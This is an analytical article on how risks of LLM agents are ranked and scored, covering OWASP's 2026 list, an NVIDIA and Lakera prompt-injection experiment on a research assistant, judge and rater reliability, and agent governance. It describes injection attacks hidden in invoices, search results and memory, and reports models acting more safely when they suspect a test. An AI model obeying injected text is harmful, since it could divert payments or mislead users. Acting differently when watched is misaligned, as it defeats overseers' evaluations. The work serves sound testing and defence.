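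The ranking depends on how much weight the vote gets. With 75 percent of the weight on the vote and 25 percent on incident records, and using places instead of scores for simplicity, we get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12, or 3.75, for prompt injection and 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2, or 10.25, for misinformation. A lower number means a greater risk, so prompt injection ranks well ahead. Misinformation would overtake it if the vote's weight fell below about 45 percent.

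Lambros and Wilson placed three of the ten published entries by vote alone because they couldn't estimate how many cases of each the models had missed. These entries are data poisoning, vector store weaknesses and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources).

The paper calls the expert ranking robust because using four other classifiers didn't change the order. But a classifier can only affect the incident ranking, so this test can't show whether the experts are right. Three of the four also appear to be models that originally labelled the records.

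### The rise of excessive agency

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in 2025 to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that an application has this weakness if it can do damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. An unused permission to edit vendor records would be an example.

The entry probably rose because more applications now take actions. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents with memory and access to tools had become the norm by 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from another security company, reports that the incident data clearly agree with the vote on this entry.

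Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects in the ReversingLabs article that restricting an AI system also restricts its ability to find and close its own security gaps. This may apply to an agent that maintains software, but an agent that pays bills seems unlikely to become less secure by losing permission to edit vendor records.

The rise is better supported than the exact place. Lambros and Wilson repeated the blend 16,000 times with different plausible values for the votes and incident rates. They report a tie for third to fifth place among excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning, because the results for these three overlapped so much. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure swap the top two places depending on the method. The published list also numbers the last four entries from seventh to tenth, although the analysis couldn't separate them.

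### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used only raw incident counts. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti treats the low count as a sign that defences are working.

This could be true, but incident counts can't confirm it. If a high count is taken as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defences, no count could move a risk down the list. A better test would compare companies with and without defences, or count blocked attempts. Wilson's own comments make the optimistic reading harder to accept. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, so defences outside the model would have to make up the difference.

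The way incidents are classified could also explain some of the gap. An attacker may use an injection to extract an application's hidden instructions, and that attack could be recorded as either an injection or a leak of the instructions. Lambros and Wilson report that the models had difficulty separating the two categories.

Suppose criminals send the accounts-payable agent 50 injected invoices a month and a filter stops 49 of them. The company's records show one incident a month, but without the filter there might be 50. An expert who ranks injection first may be thinking of the 50. That larger number is the right one for deciding whether to keep paying for the filter, but the smaller one is a better guide to whether to spend additional money on preventing injection or on something else.

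### Low impact and first place

In the NVIDIA and Lakera framework, Ghosh and colleagues class prompt injection as low impact, while OWASP's agentic list starts with goal hijack, which attackers often carry out by prompt injection. Both placements can be reasonable because the two lists describe different parts of an attack.

An injection by itself only changes what a model writes, so an analyst could rate it low and record any theft under another heading. Goal hijack also covers what the agent does next, so an analyst who considers both how easy the attack is and what it leads to could rank it first. The low rating is dangerous only if readers take it to mean they can ignore injections.

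OWASP's own documents also rank similar risks differently. Goal hijack is first in the agentic Top 10. Its closest match in AIVSS, goal manipulation, is third in the contributor survey and tenth both in the AIVSS list and by formula score.

### What distorts a vote

Security experts read many of the same reports, and those who vote on a new list usually know the old one. Lambros and Wilson warn that voters may favour risks they have read about recently and stay close to last year's order.

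Errors that voters share don't average out. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent voters. With 29 voters and a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, that is about 3.1 voters. With 1,000 voters it would still be only 3.3. Recruiting more people from the same conferences would therefore add little. It would help more to include people with different experience, such as fraud investigators or the staff who run payment systems.

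Some voters also have a commercial interest in the result. Wilson, for example, is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026). OWASP (2026) welcomed new industry sponsors when it announced the list. Its earlier announcement of the agentic Top 10 included endorsements from many security vendors, and one of them, HUMAN, used its endorsement to promote its own product.

None of this shows that anyone voted dishonestly, and security company employees often know the most about attacks. The likelier problem is that they deal every day with the risks their products address and think less about the others. A risk that calls for a filter might then rank above one that a company can fix for free by removing a permission. If OWASP published the votes by type of employer, outsiders could check whether security companies rank risks differently from companies that use agents.

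### What distorts an incident count

Most of the "incidents" in OWASP's data are recorded flaws rather than attacks. Of the 6,639 labelled records, 6,297 (95 percent) come from vulnerability databases, which list a flaw whether or not anybody has used it. If three to five percent of these flaws have known exploits, as with catalogued vulnerabilities in general, that is only about 190 to 315 records. The count therefore mostly measures which flaws people looked for, found and published. A theft through one company's badly configured payment agent might never enter such a database, because there is no product flaw to list.

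The other 342 records come from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies that relies on news summaries. Publicity affects these records most, since a deepfake of a politician is more likely to make the news than a misdirected supplier payment. Lambros and Wilson say that misinformation ranks high largely because of this small group of records, but they didn't measure how many of the group's labels were correct.

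For 16 of the 20 candidate risks, they also didn't directly measure how many of the AIAAIC cases the models missed. They assumed that the models had found roughly 1 percent and scaled up the counts to match, so one record could count as about 100. They call the assumption conservative, but it lets a few news stories strongly affect the ranking. If misinformation is among the 16, its second place may result as much from this assumption as from the records.

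Under-reporting can change the order because it affects some risks more than others. Suppose agents leak personal data 100 times in a year and divert payments 400 times. If companies disclose half of the leaks because the law forces them to, but only 5 percent of the diverted payments, the public record will show 50 leaks and 20 diversions.

Even a complete count of incidents would leave out the number of systems in which each failure could have happened. If 40 of 10,000 coding agents and 10 of 500 payment agents suffer an incident, coding agents have four times as many incidents, but a payment agent is five times as likely to have one. Lambros and Wilson correct for classification errors but not for how many systems are exposed to each risk. A count also gives a $100 loss the same weight as a $1 million loss.

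The incident record for agents alone is too small to support a ranking. OWASP's agentic security group supplied 46 incidents that it had collected separately, an average of fewer than five for each entry in its Top 10. When Lambros and Wilson classified these incidents by their own method, they reproduced only 26 percent of the original labels.

A company can at least keep better records of its own agents. It knows that its accounts-payable agent makes about 400 payments in 20 working days, so it can calculate a failure rate, and it can log blocked attempts that no public database would include. It would still learn slowly about rare failures. If none of the 400 payments in a month is diverted and each carries the same independent risk, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or a long-run average of three diverted payments a month.

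## Whether the scores can be measured reliably

A company that doesn't want to wait years to see how its agent fails can provoke failures in a test. It still has to decide what to try, how many times to try it and who judges the results, and all of these choices affect the score. Ghosh and colleagues name four difficulties in assessing agents:

- *Coverage.* An agent can behave in too many ways for people to try by hand, and automating the search remains an open problem. Someone testing the accounts-payable agent with 20 attack wordings, 5 hiding places and 10 invoice layouts would have 1,000 combinations before repeating any of them.
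- *Threat discovery.* Engineers may know the weaknesses of every component and still not foresee what happens when a model, its tools and outside data interact.
- *Impact.* It is hard to measure how severe, plausible and far-reaching a failure is when one decision leads to several others.
- *Change.* An update to the model, the tools or the code can make an assessment obsolete shortly after someone finishes it.

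### The AI-Q experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tried a testing method on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from a user's documents and the web. The assistant breaks a request into smaller queries, searches for sources and summarises them. It then refines the summary with further searches and formats the final report.

The method treats this workflow as a graph whose nodes are models, tools and memory, and whose edges are what they pass to each other. An injection probe inserts hostile text at a chosen point, and an evaluation probe scores what a later node produces. An injection probe can put the text directly into the search results, so the tester knows that the summariser received it. If the tester instead hid an instruction in a document and nothing happened, they would not know whether the search had missed the document or the summariser had failed to follow the instruction.

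The experiment had 22 scenarios. In eight, the user was the attacker, for example by asking about methamphetamine production. In the other 14, an innocent user asked for a report on cystic fibrosis or Amazon's 2023 finances, and the attack was in the search results. It might be an instruction to include a phishing link, false financial figures or biased medical advice.

Each scenario had 21 attacks. Human testers wrote the first ones, and an attack-writing agent from Lakera produced variants. The researchers ran every attack five times, which makes 22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs. They scored each run after the first summary, after the refinement and after the final report, for 6,930 measurements in total.

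Scores run from 0 to 1. A few scenarios use simple text matching, but 17 of the 22 use a language model as a judge, which can give only 0, 0.5 or 1. In one scenario, the attacker wants a link containing the user's details, and a link without them scores 0.5.

| Source of the attack | Mean score after first summary | Mean score after final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

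Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the pipeline gives moderate protection against hostile data and almost none against a hostile user. This is probably because each step rewrites the report to fit the user's request, which tends to remove unrelated text but keeps whatever the user asked for. They also say the pipeline amplifies direct attacks, but a rise of 0.02 across eight scenarios is weak evidence for that.

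The last two steps probably each removed about a third of the risk from search results, not the reported 68 and 65 percent. Two reductions that large would leave a score of about 0.04. The published means fit much better if 68 and 65 percent are the shares of the risk that remained after each step.

At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The methamphetamine scenarios scored about 0.6 at all three points, while memory poisoning scored comparatively low.

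The researchers then told the model that writes the final report not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. In four scenarios that tried to insert such text, the mean score fell by about 50 percent, but at least one attack still succeeded fully in each. They had picked these scenarios because the assistant was consistently vulnerable to them, and the new instruction targeted these attacks, so it might be much less effective against others. They also didn't measure whether the instruction made the reports worse, for instance by removing useful references.

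A further experiment used 200 attacks in each of 11 categories, with harmful requests hidden in scientific topics. Prompt rules and a small model that screens for unsafe content reduced the attacks' success rate from 24.0 to 3.7 percent.

Ghosh and colleagues have published 10,796 recorded runs as the Nemotron-AIQ Agentic Safety Dataset. Each record includes the intermediate steps, so other researchers can score the same runs with a different judge. The dataset has 2,596 security runs without defences, while the paper describes 2,310. Anyone trying to reproduce the published means would first have to work out which runs went into them.

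### What the experiment can't establish

The research assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, and no agent chooses which tools to use. Ghosh and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes an attack easier to trace through the system. It also means that every run passes the same three probes, whereas an agent that chose its own steps might bypass one.

The fall from 0.38 to 0.17 may not generalise to other agents. The research assistant rewrites its text several times before anyone sees it, and each rewrite can remove a hostile instruction. The accounts-payable agent reads an invoice and pays it, so the instruction has fewer chances to disappear. In an agent that chooses its tools, the instruction could also change what the agent does next.

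The assistant's tools can only search, so the experiment doesn't cover tool misuse, which AIVSS lists first among its risks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the experiment also leaves out long manipulative conversations, attacks that depend on timing, and accidental failures. They call their findings early and directional.

Injecting text in the middle of a workflow also skips the question of whether an attack would ever get there. A ranking needs both parts:

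chance of success = chance that the text arrives × chance that the agent obeys it

Suppose the accounts-payable agent obeys 40 percent of the hostile invoices that testers place directly in its input, but its mail filter lets through only 5 percent of such invoices. An attack sent by mail then succeeds 2 percent of the time. Another agent reads public web pages with no filter and obeys 10 percent of attacks, so 10 percent succeed. A ranking based on these test results would put the accounts-payable agent first, although attacks on the other agent succeed five times as often.

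Even this multiplication may overstate the risk, because text that an attacker writes both to rank highly in a search and to manipulate the model may do worse at each than text written for only one.

The experiment makes little progress on measuring impact, because its scores measure how fully the attacker's goal was met, regardless of how much harm that would do. An assistant that prints "SYSTEM COMPROMISED" scores 1, and so does one that gives false medical facts. Averaging the scores also treats two half-successes as equal to one full success, a problem shared by other ordinal ratings.

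### How many runs are enough

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent runs, all without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
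|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 105 | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that fails in all five test runs could still work nearly half the time. To show that an attack's success rate is below 0.1 percent, a company would need about 3,000 runs with no successes for each scenario, or 66,000 for all 22.

Three of the AI-Q scenarios had no success in 105 runs. The 2.8 percent upper limit on their success rate is too low, because the 105 runs were 21 attacks repeated five times, and an attack that fails once is more likely to fail again. If repeats always gave the same result, the 105 runs would count as only 21 independent runs, and the limit would be 13 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, they would count as 35, and the limit would be about 8 percent. Many of the attacks were also variants of each other, which further reduces the effective number of independent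 runs.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Nasr and colleagues showed how much worse a system can do when attackers adapt their methods.

A scenario is also more likely to have at least one success when it is run more times. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 105 independent runs. If a fix reduced a success rate from 60 percent to 1 percent, the highest score in the test would probably still be 1. So the attacks that got past the new instruction in the AI-Q experiment show that it can fail, but not how often it does.

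Sampling error matters even more when comparing two agents. Suppose attackers succeed in 10 of 105 independent runs against one agent and 15 of 105 against another. The second agent looks about 5 percentage points worse, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 4 points better to 13.5 points worse, so these results aren't enough to rank them.

### Mistakes by the judge

The judge can also be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. Ghosh and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human labels on 99 final reports and found that 76 matched. The judge scored 14 reports lower than the humans did and 9 higher, and its mean score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the humans. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant bias, but 23 disagreements are too few to rule one out.

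Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose the judge and the humans each gave 65 percent of the reports a score of 0, 10 percent a score of 0.5 and 25 percent a score of 1, for a mean of 0.30. Two raters assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree on 49.5 percent of the reports. Cohen's kappa would then be (0.768 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495), or about 0.54, which sounds much less impressive than 76.8 percent.

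*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Judging errors distort the measured success rate most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test invoices actually divert a payment. The judge misses one of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. It therefore counts about 59 successes, and the measured rate is 5.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent.

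A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

With a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, this gives about 1 percent. If the false alarm rate were really 4 percent, the answer would double to about 2 percent. Even if all 99 human labels were for failed attacks, they would measure a false alarm rate of 5 percent only to within about 4 points either way.

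Using several judges can reduce both false alarms and misses. If three judges made independent mistakes at these rates and the majority decided, the false alarm rate would fall from 5 percent to 0.7 percent and the miss rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. The test of 1,000 invoices would then show about 17 successes instead of 59. Ghosh and colleagues also found that asking several judges before flagging an error can reduce false alarms. However, language models may make the same mistakes, and then a majority vote removes fewer of them.

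In an experiment on harmful scientific requests, three candidate judge models agreed only 66 percent of the time. The researchers manually reviewed a sample of runs and chose the model with the fewest false alarms. People should check some of the runs the judge passes as well as those it flags, because otherwise nobody will find the attacks it missed.

Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. They seem to have disagreed about what an AI system should do, so averaging their ratings would only hide the disagreement.

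Some tests can avoid most of this. A program can check whether the accounts-payable agent paid the right account, without a judge. Caban points out that reliability between raters is undefined when a single fixed rule does the scoring. The rule can still miss things, such as a phishing link that the agent has shortened when the program searches for the exact link.

### How far trained people agree on CVSS

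For the ratings in a severity score, the judges are usually people. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate common flaws with version 3.1. The respondents had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, but they often disagreed:

| Metric | Flaw | Main split in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Chrome flaw triggered by a web page | Network 70%, Local 30% |
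| Attack Vector | Acrobat flaw triggered by a PDF | Local 60%, Network 40% |
| User Interaction | Malicious code stored on a web page | Required 58%, None 42% |
| Scope | Five different flaws | Unchanged about 60%, Changed about 40% |

The Scope metric recorded whether an attack affected anything beyond the flawed component. One respondent wrote that asking ten people about it would get "10 coin tosses". CVSS v4.0 replaced Scope with separate ratings for subsequent systems, but assessors still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

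The argument over the PDF could easily recur with the invoice. The guide to version 3.1 recommends Local when one component receives hostile data over the network and passes it to a separate, flawed component. An invoice that a mail server passes to the accounts-payable agent arguably fits that description, although many assessors would call an attack by email a network attack.

Individual respondents were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them each rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed band. Two of the four flaws in this follow-up were minor deficiencies that some respondents didn't consider vulnerabilities, but without them 42 percent of ratings still changed band.

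Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts find difficult, so these figures probably overstate disagreement across all metrics. The respondents also worked from short descriptions, whereas at work more than half usually have colleagues review their scores. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, though about 30 percent of respondents had never read them.

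A company can probably be more consistent than a random group of assessors. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares CVSS 3.1 scores from the organisations that publish vulnerability records. Oracle gave consistent scores to its many records with matching descriptions. A company that always makes the same mistake would also look consistent, but the mistake would distort the ranking of its own findings less than comparisons with other companies.

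Disagreement about a CVSS score carries over into the AIVSS score. If one assessor gives the invoice finding a base score of 7.0 and another gives it 8.0, the AIVSS scores are 8.6 and 9.1. The formula halves the gap, but the finding is now High for one assessor and Critical for the other.

### The agreement study of AIVSS

The only published study of agreement between AIVSS raters seems to be in *Beyond the Mandate*, the analysis of an agent payment protocol. Eight people from universities and industry each rated the same five threats and ten of another 20, for 120 ratings in total. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

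Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92.3 percent of the time. The raters matched the original assessor's band in 111 of the 120 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Caban recommends a minimum alpha of 0.67, 0.70 or 0.80, depending on how serious the consequences are. The estimate just meets the strictest minimum, but the lower end of the interval is below all three.

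This is encouraging, and much better than the results for difficult CVSS metrics. But the raters had help that ordinary assessors may lack. They practised on two examples, and the rubric specified when to count non-determinism and self-modification and how to translate each attacker goal into a CVSS impact.

The test also made agreement easier to reach. A severity band such as Medium covers three points, so raters could choose different values for several metrics and still end up in the same band. The researchers fixed the threat multiplier and assumed no mitigation, so raters didn't have to judge whether a control was partial or strong. For the invoice finding, that judgement alone can change the score from 7.1 to 5.8.

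The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum and multiplies the result by 0.97 for a proof of concept. Version 0.8 gives very different answers from the same ratings:

| Threat in the study | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text misleads the agent before it signs a payment | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
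| A single agent reuses a payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
| Several agents reuse a payment authorisation | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7, Medium | 9.4, Critical |

Raters might agree even more often under version 0.8, because a flaw with a base score of 8.9 becomes Critical once the factor sum reaches 0.5. But that agreement wouldn't help a team set priorities if every flaw were rated Critical. No comparable study of version 0.8 appears to exist.

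In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, but the researchers didn't keep the individual ratings, so no one can check how closely the panelists agreed. Two platforms could have the same published average even if the panel agreed about one and was divided on the other.

In a December 2024 study, Mansour Bahar and Wazan replaced human raters with three language models, averaged their answers and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. They tested the method on nine known software flaws. The models matched the published CVSS ratings exactly for seven flaws, but matched the SSVC ratings for only one.

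The models may also have seen the published ratings in training, which would make this check too easy. The study is early work on the question, and it doesn't measure how closely trained people agree.

Agreement between raters wouldn't prove that a score measures the right thing. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares how four systems classify the same vulnerabilities: CVSS, SSVC, Microsoft's Exploitability Index and EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw. Cohen's kappa between CVSS and each of the others was between −0.01 and 0.01, so CVSS agreed with them about as often as chance would predict. The systems are meant to measure different things, so this doesn't make any of them wrong. But two teams using different systems could each score with perfect consistency and still rank the same vulnerabilities very differently.

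### When a model recognises a test

A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would in normal use, which makes the measured risk too low. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation, and in 39 percent of the others. The two other open-weight models in the comparison also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

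This is a correlation, so the suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour. An obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In one episode, the model poured a liquid after reasoning that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

If suspicion did cause the difference, the size of the error would depend on how often the model was suspicious. If the model were suspicious in 20 percent of the test episodes, the measured rate would be 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39, or 36 percent, which is close to 39. If it were suspicious in 80 percent, the measured rate would be 27 percent.

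Researchers can't reliably measure how often models recognise a test, because a model may do so without mentioning it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search of 1,680 runs for signs of test recognition. Most matches were ordinary language about the task, such as a reference to a report evaluator. The clear cases usually came with a refusal or a safe result. The researchers couldn't read encrypted reasoning and don't know how many cases they missed.

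The share can also vary between scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was more certain that it was in a safety evaluation when the task involved safety research.

Test designers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. One AI-Q attack asked the assistant to insert the address "test@test.com" into a link, which might have revealed the test to the model, although Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether it did. The company could test its accounts-payable agent with copies of real invoices, realistic account numbers and a normal day's workload.

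Models can also be ranked in the wrong order if some recognize tests more often than others. Suppose two models would each act unsafely in 39 percent of real cases and in 24 percent of cases where they suspect a test. If the first suspects 80 percent of the tests and the second 10 percent, their measured rates will be 27 and 37.5 percent. A company choosing between them would prefer the first model, although it is no safer in use.

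## How rankings are used and revised

Companies have to act on these scores even though the underlying measurements are unreliable. They can use a score to decide whether an agent needs senior approval, which attacks testers try and which flaw engineers fix first. Using scores this way also gives people reasons to influence them.

### Sorting agents into tiers

A company with dozens of agents needs to rank them roughly before it tests any, because testing is expensive. TrustX ARC suits this stage because an agent's owner can complete it without having found any flaws. In the process Liu and colleagues describe, the owner enters the agent's name, type, industry and region, selects which of six properties of agency the agent has, and picks an autonomy level. The owner then rates the twelve dimensions, and the online tool assigns a tier. A final checklist covers matters such as personal data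 and credit decisions. The answers affect which controls the tool recommends, but not the tier.

| Tier | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2 | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| 3 | Validation by a third party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly approval by the company's board |

The accounts-payable agent is in Tier 3, so the company could expect to pay an outsider to validate it. A system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest agent. This is sensible because a compromised agent can mislead the others, but it also gives owners a reason to describe connected agents as separate systems.

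Liu and colleagues demonstrate the tiers on made-up profiles and report no trial at a company. It is therefore unknown whether two owners would put the same agent in the same tier, or whether the extra controls in Tier 3 are worth their cost.

### Release gates

OWASP recommends that two groups run a checkpoint before an agent goes into production. A governance board of senior staff, including the heads of security, legal and privacy, decides which kinds of agent the company allows, where they may run and what controls each risk level needs. A classification committee of security, privacy and engineering specialists then rates each agent High, Moderate or Low. The rating determines how much review and testing the agent gets, and whether the decision goes to the board or a small release committee.

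The committee is supposed to use AIVSS scores along with its own judgement, but OWASP sets no cut-off for turning scores into ratings. One would be hard to set because AIVSS scores apply to individual findings, while the committee rates whole agents. Rating each agent by its worst finding would be the simplest rule, but it might send nearly every agent with a known flaw to the board, since all ten of OWASP's worked examples are High or Critical before mitigation. With that many cases, the board would probably start approving them without reading them.

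The process is also partly circular. The committee uses scores to decide how much testing an agent needs, but many of the findings behind those scores come from testing. An agent that nobody has examined has no findings, so it looks safe and may go through the short review.

A company can avoid this problem by making the first gate depend on what the agent can reach. Suppose any agent that can spend more than $50,000 a day without approval has to go to the board, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. The accounts-payable agent can spend $200,000, so it has to go to the board. If its owner requires approval for payments above $1,000 and keeps the cap of 20 payments a day, the agent can spend only $20,000 a day without approval and no longer has to go. The owner then has a reason to reduce the exposure instead of arguing about a rating.

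### Choosing what to attack

Ghosh and colleagues chose the 22 scenarios for their research assistant based on deployment prevalence, readiness for evaluation, and relevance to what the assistant does. When designing each scenario, they also considered the agent's intended use, what it can do, where testers could insert and observe text, and the worst possible outcome. This ruled out some pointless tests, such as having users try to steal their own data, and identified some valuable ones, such as getting the assistant to leak private data through a link.

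Relevance and worst outcome are good reasons to pick a test, but readiness is a matter of convenience, and it seems to have affected which tests Ghosh and colleagues chose. None of the eight categories in their table of tests matches an entry in the high-impact row of their risk table. Relevance explains part of this, since the assistant has no second agent to collude with. But they also write that agent impersonation and deception among several agents have very high impact and need more advanced metrics, and that compromised permissions are hard to assess when the software for building agents doesn't support a standard way to authorise actions. A team that picks tests by readiness will keep postponing tests for these risks.

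The bias can also reinforce itself. A company that tests only what is easy to test will find flaws only there. If it then uses its own records to judge which flaws are common, the same tests will look like the right choice next year.

For the accounts-payable agent, the injected invoice is easy to test because a program can check in one run where the money went. Poisoned memory is harder to test because the tester has to plant something false, wait for later invoices and trace any wrong payment back to its source. If the company prioritized tests by readiness, it would start with the invoice and might leave the memory untested for years, although it estimated that poisoned memory would cost it $600,000.

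The company could reserve part of its testing budget, perhaps a fifth, for the risks with the largest possible losses, even if they are hard to test. The first tests can be crude. For example, a tester could write a false bank account directly into the agent's memory and watch the next ten payments. This would show what happens once the false account is in memory, but not whether an attacker could put it there. The company should mark any risks it still hasn't tested as "not tested", because readers can easily mistake a blank entry for a low one.

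### Repairing the flaw or restricting the agent

OWASP tells teams to order their repairs mainly by the AIVSS score, not the CVSS score. It treats findings in the same band as equal, so a team with six Critical findings needs its own way to choose among them, such as comparing how much risk each repair removes per dollar.

When the uplift far exceeds the base score, OWASP favors restricting the agent over patching the flaw. It suggests giving the agent less autonomy, fewer tools, shorter memory and more human oversight. The accounts-payable agent has a factor sum of 5.5, so its uplift exceeds the base score whenever the base score is below about 3.5.

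Suppose an outsider can email the agent and get it to remember the wrong payment date for a supplier. The harm is a few late payments, so the base score is 2.1. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 4.2, and the AIVSS score is 6.3. Following the advice, the company wipes the agent's memory after each session. The persistence factor falls from 1 to 0.5, but the score falls only to 5.9. In practice the restriction reduces the risk by much more, because a wrong date now disappears when the session ends.

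The restriction also makes the more expensive kind of memory poisoning harder. This is a better argument for restrictions than the arithmetic, because a restriction can reduce the harm from several flaws, including some nobody has found yet, while a patch deals with only one. However, the agent has to relearn each supplier's habits every session, which may cause more mistakes even when nobody is attacking it.

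For the injected invoice, the advice is the opposite. The base score is 7.0 and the uplift is only 1.6, so a team would conclude that the flaw matters most and add the missing account check. That is a good repair, but restricting the agent can also help substantially even when the uplift is small. Requiring approval above $1,000 would still cut the money exposed by 90 percent.

### Audits and certification

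OWASP expects auditors to use its ten risks as a checklist and companies to copy the scores into the risk registers they use for other business risks. Along with version 0.8, it released a crosswalk to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A crosswalk matches the entries of one document to those of another, so a company can reuse work it has already done. It can show which requirement an AIVSS finding about access control relates to, but not whether a score of 5.8 is good enough to pass.

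OWASP states in its disclaimer that scores depend on the assessor's inputs and judgement, and that using the system does not guarantee security or certify a product. An auditor should therefore ask for the evidence behind a score, especially the test results behind any claim of strong mitigation.

### What governments ask for

The most prominent public guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. It sorts risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario:

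| Category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
| Structural | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system strains, then accept false outputs as true |
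| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

In the chapter on risks, the agencies don't score these categories or rank them by severity, but they do rely on several factors that scoring systems use. They write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they repeatedly mention autonomy, sensitive data and the stakes of an action.

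Some guidance limits how agents are used instead of ranking their risks. Under this guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also consider whether a simpler solution would work, or whether they need the task done at all. The accounts-payable agent exceeds these limits because it reads bank details and sends up to $200,000 a day without approval.

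The agencies also recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve any with high stakes. This seems inconsistent with their advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, though they may expect some organisations to go further. They don't specify what makes stakes high, so the company would have to pick an amount. Approval by several agents may add less protection than it seems to, since agents built on the same model could all obey the same hidden instruction.

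In the procurement scenario, the organisation gives its agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a tool that everyone had considered low-risk, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. The organisation was wrong to rate the tool by itself, because an attacker who controlled it could use all the agent's permissions.

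In a follow-up of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring and ways to interrupt an agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the agency's advice to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The joint guidance's conclusion, quoted by ASIS International, similarly recommends that organisations start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and keep assessing agents against evolving threats.

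Deciding when assurance has matured is harder. Before raising a $1,000 limit, the company might want 95 percent confidence that fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes wrong. That would take about 3,000 payments without an error, or 150 working days at 20 payments a day. Even then, the company would have learned mostly about accidents, because an attacker may wait until the limit is $10,000.

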